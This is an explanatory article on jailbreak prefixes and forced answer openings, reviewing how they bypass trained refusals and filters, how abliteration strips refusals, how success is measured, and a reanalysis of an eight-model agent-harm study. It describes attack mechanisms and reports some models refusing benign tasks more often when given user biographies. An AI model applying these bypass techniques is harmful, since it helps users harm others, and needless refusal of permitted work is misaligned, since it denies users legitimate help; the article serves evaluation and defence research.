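# Jailbreak prefixes against frontier and open-weight AI models: effects on harmful-task completion and differences in protection

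## What a jailbreak prefix is and how its effect is measured

A jailbreak prefix is a short, reusable text that a user puts before a harmful request so that an AI model will carry out the request instead of refusing it. The wording of the request stays the same. Prefixes are one kind of jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The models discussed here are large language models, programs that continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some developers, such as OpenAI with GPT and Anthropic with Claude, sell access to their models and keep the parameters private. Others, including DeepSeek and Meta, have released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers.

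A prefix is easy to test because the same few lines can be added before hundreds of requests to any number of models, but its effect varies widely. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave several models the same harmful tasks with and without one prefix. The prefix more than doubled the harmful work that DeepSeek 3.2 completed, but more than halved the already low amount that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed. Interpreting such a difference requires knowing where the prefix was placed, what stood between the model and the user, and how the answers were scored.

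### Where the text goes

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, explains how software assembles this sequence. The system prompt comes first and gives standing instructions on how the model should act. It is followed by the earlier user and model turns, the user's new message, and a marker that opens the model's answer. Special tokens show where each part begins and ends, and they differ between models, even between two trained from the same base. If the final marker is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

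A jailbreak prefix normally goes at the start of the newest user message, directly before the request. A programmer using the model through an API (an interface for software) can often write the system prompt too, and can supply invented earlier turns, including turns that appear to come from the model.

The last place an attacker can put a prefix is the start of the answer. The attacker writes the model's first words and the model continues from them, a technique known as prefilling, or a forced answer opening. Prefilling also has ordinary uses. Hugging Face gives the example of starting an answer in a data format so that the rest comes out in that format. A reasoning model writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer, and the user can prefill either part. Prefilling the visible answer closes the reasoning block before the model has generated anything, while prefilling the reasoning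 block leaves it open.

Providers can block users from writing the beginning of the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's API has returned an error for such attempts since the Claude 4.6 models, though it still accepts assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. Nobody can enforce such a rule on a downloaded model.

Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, but the two differ in who controls the text and who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the user writes the text and wants the harmful result, and the victims are usually other people, such as the targets of a fraud. A forced answer opening has the same author and the same victims, but it requires control over the model's side of the conversation. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else,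 who is typically the victim. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" and warns that an attacker may in effect gain the use of whatever tools the system can operate. It advises using safeguards that are not themselves language models to limit what the system can do. Such limits help a user whose assistant has read an email containing hidden instructions, but they do little to stop a user who wants a harmful text.

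Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST classified it as direct prompt injection. Simon Willison, a programmer who did much to popularise the term prompt injection in 2022, calls this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

### Trained refusals and outside filters

A developer trains a model to refuse by adjusting its parameters until a refusal is the likely continuation of a harmful request. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write that the model then gives a high probability to refusal words immediately after a harmful prompt. This model-level safeguard is part of the parameters, so every copy of the model has it. But it is only a tendency, and other text in the input can shift it.

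System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a provider runs around the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that sort text into allowed and disallowed, on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its responses as they are generated. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the policy areas they cover, including cyberattacks and biological harm. The classifiers can block a response before it starts or partway through, and the customer should discard any partial text. The same document warns that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-science work can also trigger them. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes a narrower set of filters for an earlier model, aimed only at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

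Anthropic treats a classifier block and a refusal by the model itself as distinct events. Testers should do the same, but this is not always easy because testing a closed model through its provider's service tests both layers at once. A prefix can overcome the model's trained refusal and still produce no answer because a filter blocks the output. Anthropic also describes an option to pass a declined request automatically to another Claude model. An evaluator who turns this on and does not check which model replied could attribute the answer to the wrong one.

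Struppek and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads a model and runs it locally can disable external filters, so its developer has to rely mainly on trained refusals. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still put filters around it. For misuse, the most important comparison is therefore often between a closed model with its filters and an open-weight model without any. This comparison fairly reflects what attackers face with each model, but it is weak evidence about which developer did better refusal training.

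Abliteration edits an open-weight model's parameters to remove its trained refusals. Once a model no longer refuses, a jailbreak prefix is unnecessary. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a CBS News article, reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

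### Refusals, completion and success rates

Researchers use three main measures, and they answer different questions.

The refusal rate is the share of tasks that the model declines. Measuring it requires a rule for tasks that the model starts and then stops. In AgentHarm, the collection of harmful multi-step tasks that Yildirim used, a task counts as refused if any message contains a refusal, even after the model has begun to use its tools.

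The harm score is a grade from 0 to 1 for how fully an agent, a model that acts through tools such as search or email, completed its task. In AgentHarm, each task has its own criteria, and a run can earn partial credit. Yildirim explains that the score is meant to distinguish a jailbreak that works from one that stops refusals but leaves the model less capable.

In an invented example, a model is given 100 harmful tasks. Without a prefix, it refuses 60 and completes the other 40. With a prefix, it refuses only 20 but completes just half of the other 80, so the number of completed tasks is still 40.

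| | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused | 60 | 20 |
| Tasks not refused | 40 | 80 |
| Completed, of those not refused | 100% | 50% |
| Harmful tasks completed, of all 100 | 40 | 40 |

The prefix is a serious attack when measured by refusals, since it removed two thirds of them, but it did not change the rate of harmful completion. Both measures are needed, because the completion rate alone doesn't show the 40 extra tasks that the model attempted and failed, some of which it might finish on a second try. A mean harm score can leave out even more, because 40 finished tasks out of 100 and 80 half-finished ones both give a mean of 0.40.

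Something close to this happened with Gemini 3 Pro in Yildirim's experiment. The prefix cut its refusals from 61.9% to 44.9% of tasks, while its mean harm score went from 23.3% to 22.8%. If the refused tasks had all scored zero, the average on the rest would have dropped from about 61% to about 41%. The true averages may differ somewhat, because a run can earn some credit before it ends in a refusal. The paper's text nevertheless lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models whose harm scores rose sharply as refusals fell, which is inconsistent with the scores it reports.

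The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that counts as harmful under a stated threshold. Despite its name it usually counts requests, and an attacker may get several tries at each. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version as

ASR = (1/n) × (number of requests with at least one successful answer in up to K tries),

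where n is the number of requests. The K matters enormously. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, a single try succeeds once in a hundred times, and 90 tries succeed about 60% of the time, though the attack has not become any better.

Repeating a plain request many times can look like a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old, small open-weight model from Meta, without any attack. None succeeded on a single try. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, at a common default setting for randomness, half of the requests produced at least one answer that their stricter grader counted as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reached a success rate of 83% on a model of the same family by repeating each plain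 request 50 times at a much higher randomness setting. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% against that model, although with a different grader. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also found that many of the 160 requests behind both figures were not harmful, such as a request for tips on adult dating apps. A prefix should be credited with an effect only if it succeeds more often than the same number of plain repeats, on requests that a model ought to refuse.

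### What a judge model decides

Few teams can pay people to read thousands of answers, so most use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge receives the request, the answer and written criteria, and returns a label or a score. Keyword matching, an older and cruder method, counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak.

The measured success of an attack can depend heavily on the scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. Across 150 combinations of request and model, keyword matching counted 144 successes (96.0%), a classifier trained on human preferences counted 94, and a judge model that checked for refusal, specificity and convincingness counted 4 (2.7%). The team read the final answers from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 had only translated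 the request back into English. On another attack, which uses a fictional scenario, the judge was more lenient than the classifier, counting 56 successes where the classifier counted none. Without human labels for the individual answers, it is impossible to tell how many of those 56 were correct.

A judge that gives scores also needs a threshold for success. The judge in this experiment rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, converts the two ratings to a combined score between 0 and 1, and sets the score to zero if the answer is a refusal. An answer rated 4 on both scores 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues would count this as a success because it is above their threshold of 0.5, but it would fail at a threshold of 0.8. Struppek and colleagues use 0.8 on a different scale, on which a judge rates how far an answer helps with the harmful aim. They also require a second judge to agree, which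 makes their success rates conservative, so these rates cannot be compared with those from a looser test.

Judges also make plain errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that five attack methods had drawn from four open-weight models. The human scale had five levels, and harm began at level 3, partial compliance with caveats. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, but the team labelled only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy cases, especially flat refusals. The annotators also assessed compliance, not accuracy, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. AgentHarm's criteria for a finished task are stricter.

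A judge's error rates can differ between models, which makes its errors matter more for comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case of two systems that each give harmful answers to exactly 50% of requests, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the expected reported success rate is 46% (0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16%). If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second system, the expected rate is 60%. The first system then looks clearly safer, although both give harmful answers equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

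These problems make some kinds of evidence more useful than others. Yildirim's experiment is a good starting point because it keeps the prefix, tasks and judge fixed while changing the model, and reports both refusals and completion. Forced answer openings test the mechanism of refusal most directly, and Struppek and colleagues tried them on 50 open-weight models, enough to see whether size or developer makes a difference. Tests of publicly available jailbreaks on DeepSeek and GLM, another Chinese family of open-weight models, better reflect what an unskilled attacker could do. A test of one template on 23 models allows a broader comparison between developers. Attempts to find a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, show what resources an attack requires, which success rates don't measure. Measurements of how much ability a jailbroken model keeps are relevant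 to the gap in the invented example between a model that no longer refuses and one that completes the task.

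## One prefix tested on eight AI agents

Yildirim, a researcher at Northeastern University, designed the March 2026 study mainly to find out whether personal information about a user changes how much harmful work an agent will do. Yildirim added the jailbreak prefix to test whether any protective effect of that information would survive an attack. The prefix affected DeepSeek 3.2 far more than the personal information did, but it had little effect on several other models.

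The other seven models were closed: GPT 5.2 and GPT 5-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model received 176 AgentHarm tasks in three forms: benign, harmful, and harmful with the prefix in front. Yildirim ran each form with no information about the user, with a generic biography (an office job and a few ordinary hobbies), and with the same biography plus one sentence disclosing a mental health condition. Each model therefore faced every task under nine conditions, which allowed task-by-task comparisons.

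### How AgentHarm scores an agent

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), which also uses AgentHarm, describes the benchmark's public test set as covering eight categories of harm, including fraud and disinformation. The benchmark's tools only imitate real services, such as a search engine or a social media account, so an agent can finish a harmful task without hurting anyone. The harmful tasks have benign counterparts, which indicate how well the agent does this kind of work when it has no reason to refuse.

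GPT-4o, used as a judge model, assigns the harm scores. According to Yildirim, it receives the task description, the criteria for that task, the agent's output and, where necessary, a record of the agent's steps. Some of the checks are narrow, so even a run that looks successful may score below 1. On benign tasks, what the paper still calls a harm score measures how well the agent did the task. A separate refusal judge assesses whether the agent declined at any point.

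Hadeliya and colleagues explain that the 176 tasks consist of 44 underlying tasks, each in four versions: with or without a hint about which tool to use first, and with or without step-by-step instructions. The tasks are therefore less varied than their number suggests, which affects how much confidence the results deserve.

Yildirim adapted the prefix from earlier jailbreak research, and AgentHarm's creators had already used it in their own tests. Like many jailbreak prefixes, it tells a model to comply directly and not to refuse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those tests GPT-4o completed 48–55% of harmful tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with jailbreak templates. Developers therefore had time to train later models against this kind of text, and some of the differences below may reflect which developers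 did so.

### Results without a biography

The table covers the runs in which the model had no information about the user. Yildirim gives some of these figures only as differences between conditions, so the missing values are calculated from those differences. For GPT 5-mini's refusals on benign tasks, the table uses the 1.1% implied by the paper's tables of differences, although the paper's text gives 11.4%.

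| Model | Score, benign | Score, harmful | Score, harmful with prefix | Refused, benign | Refused, harmful | Refused, harmful with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 78.0% | 38.9% | 85.3% | 0.6% | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 51.8% | 55.9% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.2 | 62.3% | 10.1% | 23.7% | 11.4% | 48.9% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.8% | 23.3% | 22.8% | 1.1% | 61.9% | 44.9% |
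| GPT 5-mini | 75.0% | 16.0% | 13.2% | 1.1% | 44.3% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 13.7% | 13.1% | 11.4% | 86.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.8% | 94.3% | 91.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 10.2% | 4.3% | 19.3% | 88.6% | 94.9% |

The prefix had a statistically clear effect on the harm scores of only three models. DeepSeek 3.2's score rose by 46.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 39.2 to 53.5) and GPT 5.2's by 13.5 points (9.4 to 18.0), while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 5.9 points (3.1 to 9.3). Gemini 3 Flash's rise of about 4 points could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero (−1.0 to 9.3). The other four models' scores changed by less than 3 points.

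A model can have a high harm score without being very susceptible to the prefix. Gemini 3 Flash did more harmful work than DeepSeek 3.2 without a jailbreak, and an attacker would have gained little by adding the prefix to Gemini's tasks. Comparisons between developers depend heavily on whether the prefix is used. DeepSeek 3.2 scored about four times as high as Claude Haiku 4.5 on the plain harmful tasks and about twenty times as high with the prefix.

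Some of the paper's text contradicts these numbers. Yildirim reports a large rise for Gemini 3 Pro that did not happen, and writes in the abstract that jailbreak prompting sharply raises harm relative to benign conditions. But only DeepSeek 3.2 scored higher on harmful tasks with the prefix than on benign tasks, and the other seven agents scored between 21 and 64 points lower. The appendix also describes the drop in scores from benign to harmful tasks as an increase. The tables are consistent with one another, so they are a better guide than the text.

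### Fewer refusals or more completed work

A harm score can rise because an agent refuses less often or because it gets further with the tasks it accepts. The calculation made earlier for Gemini 3 Pro separates the two roughly for any model. If every refused run scores zero, then

harm score = share of runs not refused × average score of those runs,

and dividing the harm score by the share of runs not refused gives the average. *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, a 2026 paper on training agents to refuse, uses a more direct version of this measure for benign tasks: *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) defines a "non-refusal score" over the individual runs that contain no refusal. With only the published averages, division is the best available substitute.

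The assumption is not quite true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 153 of the 176 harmful tasks, so even perfect scores on the other 23 would have given it a mean harm score of 13.1%, but it scored 13.7%. At least one refused run must have earned partial credit, which Hadeliya and colleagues confirm is possible. The estimates below are therefore upper limits. They leave out the three Claude models, which each accepted too few tasks (9 to 25 per condition) for a useful average.

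| Model | Not refused, without prefix | Not refused, with prefix | Average score of those runs, without prefix | Average score of those runs, with prefix | Same average on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 52.3% | 100.0% | 74% | 85% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.8% | 73.3% | 80% | 76% | 77% |
| GPT 5.2 | 51.1% | 43.2% | 20% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.1% | 55.1% | 61% | 41% | 84% |
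| GPT 5-mini | 55.7% | 29.5% | 29% | 45% | 76% |

DeepSeek 3.2's harm score rose mostly because the model stopped refusing. If it had accepted every task and still averaged 74% on them, its score would have risen from 38.9% to about 74%, roughly three quarters of the increase that Yildirim measured. The rest must come from completing accepted tasks more fully. With the prefix, the model accepted 84 tasks that it had refused before. If its average on the other 92 had stayed the same, it would have needed to average about 97% on those 84 to reach its actual score, far above its score on benign tasks. It probably also got further on the tasks it had already been attempting.

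GPT 5.2's harm score, by contrast, more than doubled even though its refusals rose from 86 tasks to 100, a change small enough to be due to chance. The whole increase came from the tasks it did not refuse, where its average score rose from about 20% to about 55%. Partial credit on refused runs is unlikely to explain the increase. If the accepted runs had still averaged 20% with the prefix, the refused runs would have needed to average about 27%, more than the accepted runs.

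The 20% is odd, because GPT 5.2 averaged about 70% on the benign tasks that it accepted. It evidently held back on many harmful tasks in ways that the refusal judge didn't recognise as refusals. Hadeliya and colleagues ran into a similar problem with GPT-5, which often proposed a harmless alternative to the task. Their usual refusal judge missed these deflections until they changed both the judge model and its instructions. If GPT 5.2 was deflecting in the same way, its true refusal rate without the prefix was higher than 48.9%, and the prefix turned some deflections into open refusals and others into finished work. Reading the transcripts could test this guess.

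GPT 5-mini's harm score barely moved, but with the prefix the model refused far more tasks and did more of the harmful work on the tasks it accepted. Gemini 3 Pro changed in the opposite direction on both measures.

### What a short biography changes

Without the prefix, information about the user made most models somewhat more cautious. DeepSeek 3.2's harm score fell from 38.9% with no biography to 32.1% with the generic one and 29.2% with the disclosure, while its refusal rate rose from 47.7% to 56.8% and 61.9%. Gemini 3 Flash's harm score fell from 51.8% to 46.9% and 45.1%, and it also refused more often. After Yildirim corrected for testing eight models, the full biography with the disclosure reliably changed the harm scores of four models: DeepSeek 3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The generic biography alone reliably changed only DeepSeek 3.2's score.

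For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.2, this caution mostly reduced help with legitimate tasks. Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of benign tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the generic one and 46.0% with the disclosure. As a result, its score fell by 14.9 points on benign tasks, but by only 1.1 points on harmful tasks, where it was already refusing almost everything. Haiku 4.5's score fell by 12.8 points on benign tasks and 3.8 on harmful ones, and GPT 5.2's fell by 10.4 and 1.4. Only DeepSeek 3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had clearly larger falls on harmful tasks than on benign ones.

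The models differed more when the prefix was added. The next table shows their harm scores and refusal rates on the harmful tasks with the prefix, again with some cells calculated from the published differences.

| Model | Score, no biography | Score, generic biography | Score, with disclosure | Refused, no biography | Refused, generic biography | Refused, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
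| DeepSeek 3.2 | 85.3% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.9% | 51.5% | 43.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 40.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | 23.7% | 17.2% | 19.7% | 56.8% | 64.2% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.8% | 28.0% | 27.7% | 44.9% | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| GPT 5-mini | 13.2% | 11.6% | 13.0% | 70.5% | 73.9% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 85.8% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 91.5% | 93.8% | 97.2% |
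| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

DeepSeek 3.2 refused no tasks in any of the three conditions. The biographies that had raised its refusals by up to 14 points on the plain harmful tasks had no effect once the prefix was added. In Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude models, the same biographies counteracted the prefix to some extent. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the disclosure refused all 176 tasks.

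The biographies made Gemini 3 Pro refuse more often but also raised its harm score, because it scored much higher on the tasks it still accepted. By the same division as before, its average on these tasks was about 41% with no biography, 68% with the generic one and 59% with the disclosure. Yildirim's appendix nevertheless lists all the Gemini models among those whose harm scores the disclosure reduced. The prefix alone may have disrupted the model's work, and ordinary text around it may have made it less disruptive, but the study did not test this.

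The prefix's effect can also depend on the user's biography. For DeepSeek 3.2, GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect was in the same direction whichever biography was used, which makes those three results more believable. For Gemini 3 Pro, the prefix lowered the harm score by 0.5 points with no biography but raised it by 6.2 points with a mental health disclosure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lowered the score by 0.6 points with no biography and 5.0 points with the disclosure. An evaluator who tested Gemini 3 Pro only without a biography would have concluded that the prefix was harmless and missed its modest success with the disclosure.

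Personal information can also make models less careful. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave chat assistants memories of a user's earlier, harmless conversations and then asked them harmful questions. The attack success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 9.0% without memories to between 21.4% and 30.9% with them, depending on which of five memory systems was used. Against GPT-4o, it rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%. The tests used no jailbreak prefix.

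The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. Guo and colleagues tested conversation without tools, and they counted an answer with usable harmful detail as a success, rather than a completed task. The type of information probably matters most. When Guo and colleagues added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, attack success rose mainly on questions related to that theme. A memory that supplies an innocent reason for a request may make the request look legitimate. Yildirim's biographies could not have worked this way, because details such as a project coordinator's taste in films give no innocent reason for committing fraud.

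Other experiments support the point that refusals depend on text unrelated to the request. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes 706 prompts that a model completed for users with some stated identities and declined for others, with a highly significant difference between users described as Black and those described as white. The length of the text also affects refusals. When Hadeliya and colleagues added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to AgentHarm tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from 80%.

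### Why the biography may do nothing once refusals are gone

DeepSeek 3.2 responded to the biography on plain harmful tasks, so it was not ignoring the biography altogether. The following explanation of why the effect disappeared when the prefix was added is an interpretation that Yildirim did not test.

A biography could change the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) by the same factor with the prefix as without it, yet the effect could be too small to measure. On the plain harmful tasks, the biography with the disclosure raised DeepSeek 3.2's odds from 0.91 to 1.62, a factor of about 1.8. If the prefix cuts the chance of a refusal to 0.1% and the disclosure again multiplies the odds by 1.8, the chance rises to only 0.18%, and most sets of 176 tasks would still contain no refusals. Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate was still 26.7% with the prefix, and at that rate a similar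 change in the odds is easy to see.

Research on model internals suggests a further reason. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports the same pattern for a role-play jailbreak, but a jailbreak that hid requests in code suppressed both signals. A disclosure that makes a request seem riskier changes the model's assessment of harm, but this doesn't help if the prefix has stopped that assessment from triggering a refusal. Trained refusals also depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, so the model has little opportunity to become cautious later. Nobody has yet shown that this prefix works this way in DeepSeek 3.2.

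The order of the prompt may also explain the results, since the prefix came after the biography and directly before the task. Yildirim suggests that a disclosure may also trigger a keyword filter or change how much weight the model gives to other instructions. A filter outside the model could explain why a biography continued to protect some closed models but not DeepSeek 3.2, even without any difference in the models' training. Separating these possibilities would require running the same tasks with the models' filters switched off and with the biography in a different place in the prompt.

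### How much the differences can bear

With 176 tasks, sampling error is already considerable. A refusal rate near 50% has a margin of about 7 points either way if the tasks are independent, and they are not, because they come in groups of four versions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating errors for such groups together, and shows that this can make them more than three times as large on a benchmark with many questions about each passage. For groups of four, the standard error grows by a factor of

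√(1 + 3ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the results of versions of the same task. If the four versions always gave the same result, ρ would be 1 and the standard error would double. In effect there would be 44 tasks.

Yildirim's confidence intervals appear to treat the 176 tasks as independent, so they may be too narrow. Doubling their width is a severe correction, but the prefix results would still be distinguishable from no change. DeepSeek 3.2's increase would lie between about 32 and 61 points and GPT 5.2's between about 5 and 23, while the interval for Claude Haiku 4.5's decrease would only just exclude zero. The biography results are less robust. Gemini 3 Pro's increase with the prefix and a biography would no longer be distinguishable from no change, and neither would several of the smaller decreases in other models. Gemini 3 Flash's fall of 12.1 points with the disclosure still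 would be. The paired design makes the estimates more precise because, as Miller explains, comparing results question by question removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.

The study's two main tables also contain close to 300 significance tests, and at the usual 5% level some will look significant by chance. Yildirim applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among those that pass, across the eight models within each comparison. After this correction, adding the mental health disclosure to the generic biography without the jailbreak prefix had no reliable effect on any model's harmful or benign tasks. With the prefix, the disclosure lowered the harm scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the apparent effect of the mental health disclosure was therefore either an effect of including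 any biography or too small to establish.

An extra experiment on three models shows this fragility. Yildirim replaced the mental health condition with a chronic health condition or a physical disability for DeepSeek 3.2, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on benign and harmful tasks without the prefix. The mental health disclosure significantly reduced benign scores compared with the generic biography, by 3.6 points for DeepSeek 3.2 and 5.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis has exactly the same two differences, but they are not significant there because it corrects for eight models instead of three. On harmful tasks, the clearest additional effect was that the physical disability disclosure lowered DeepSeek 3.2's score by 4.6 points, and no two disclosures differed reliably from each other. The evidence that models react specially to mental health is weak, and the experiment doesn't show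 whether other disclosures would change the prefix's effect.

All of the scores depend on one judge model, GPT-4o. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared three small language models with human labels on 596 answers and found that they caught 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful ones. GPT-4o is much larger and works from detailed criteria, so these figures are weak evidence about its own error rate, but they show that results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Comparing the same model with and without the prefix would largely cancel out a constant bias, but not a bias towards a certain style of answer, because the prefix also changes how a model writes. Yildirim acknowledges that the judge may be sensitive to hedging and recommends using several judges in future work. This kind of error could easily account for a few points, but it could hardly explain DeepSeek 3.2's rise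 from 38.9% to 85.3%.

AgentHarm measures only one kind of safety, how willing a model is to carry out harmful tasks for a user. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks covering direct misuse, prompt injection and the breaking of rules to reach a goal. They found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order, with agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models that resisted this prefix may therefore be no better than the others at ignoring instructions hidden in an email.

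The most serious limitation is that the test used only one prefix. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the most effective jailbreak can differ even between models trained the same way on the same data. Chang and colleagues started with small models from an earlier project, DataDecide, which had three for each of 25 datasets. The initial training of those three differed only in the random seed. Each model then received the same safety training twice, with different random seeds, which produced 150 models. Among pairs of models from different initial training runs on the same data, the same one of 91 jailbreak templates worked best on both models in only 27% of cases. Among pairs that differed only in the random seed of the safety training, the figure was 67%.

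These models had a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and large commercial models may vary less. A template can also still work on a model where it isn't the most effective one. In the same experiment, the prompts that most often broke one model broke another from a separate training run only about 7% less often. Yildirim's results with one prefix are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek 3.2 has a severe weakness, since one successful attack is enough to establish that. They are much weaker evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 has no such weakness, because a different prefix might have worked.

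## Why the first words of an answer can decide whether a model refuses

Chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few words. On a set of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2-7B began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock phrases, and the chat version of Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% with a single phrase. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer and leaves those of later tokens much as they were. They call this shallow safety alignment. If they are right, a single text that changes the opening could remove nearly all of a model's refusals, which would make DeepSeek 3.2's drop to zero refusals less surprising.

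### Trained and untrained models, token by token

Qi and colleagues compared the two chat models with their base models, the versions that exist before a developer trains them to follow instructions and to refuse. They gave both versions a harmful request together with the first part of a harmful answer, which a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, and compared the predictions for the next token. The measure was

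D_KL(π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k)),

where x is the request, y_<k is the answer before position k, and π is a model's set of probabilities for the next token. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. It was high at the first few positions and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the untrained models would.

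Supplying the opening of an answer could greatly raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. Without a supplied opening, the base versions of Llama and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the team started their answers with a refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 1.0% and 16.4%, depending on the model and the phrase, although neither model had received safety training. The chat version of Llama gave almost no harmful answers on its own, but its rate rose to 42.1% when the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when it supplied the first 40. These rates count only answers that the judge model scored 5 out of 5 for harm.

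The arithmetic behind this is simple. The probability of a particular harmful answer is

P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token),

and training can make the product tiny by shrinking the first factor alone. Suppose a model gives a harmful first token a probability of 0.1% but would then continue with the rest 90% of the time. The harmful answer appears in 0.09% of tries. An attacker who writes the first token removes the first factor, and the rate becomes 90%.

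Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training doesn't change the second factor. People who write example answers have no reason to start a harmful one and then stop to refuse. In reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on how models learn. When a model trains on an example answer, the push on the score of each correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model can already continue a refusal once someone has begun it, so it learns little from the later words. The proof assumes that p gets close to 1, but on two Llama base models, Lyu and colleagues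 measured averages they describe as around 0.5, which would leave about half of the maximum push. The explanation is plausible, but the effect is probably weaker than the theorem suggests.

### Training a model to recover from a bad start

If shallow training causes the weakness, deeper training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half of the time, the example answer was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers.

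| Attack on Llama 2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced answer opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Forced answer opening, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Forced answer opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
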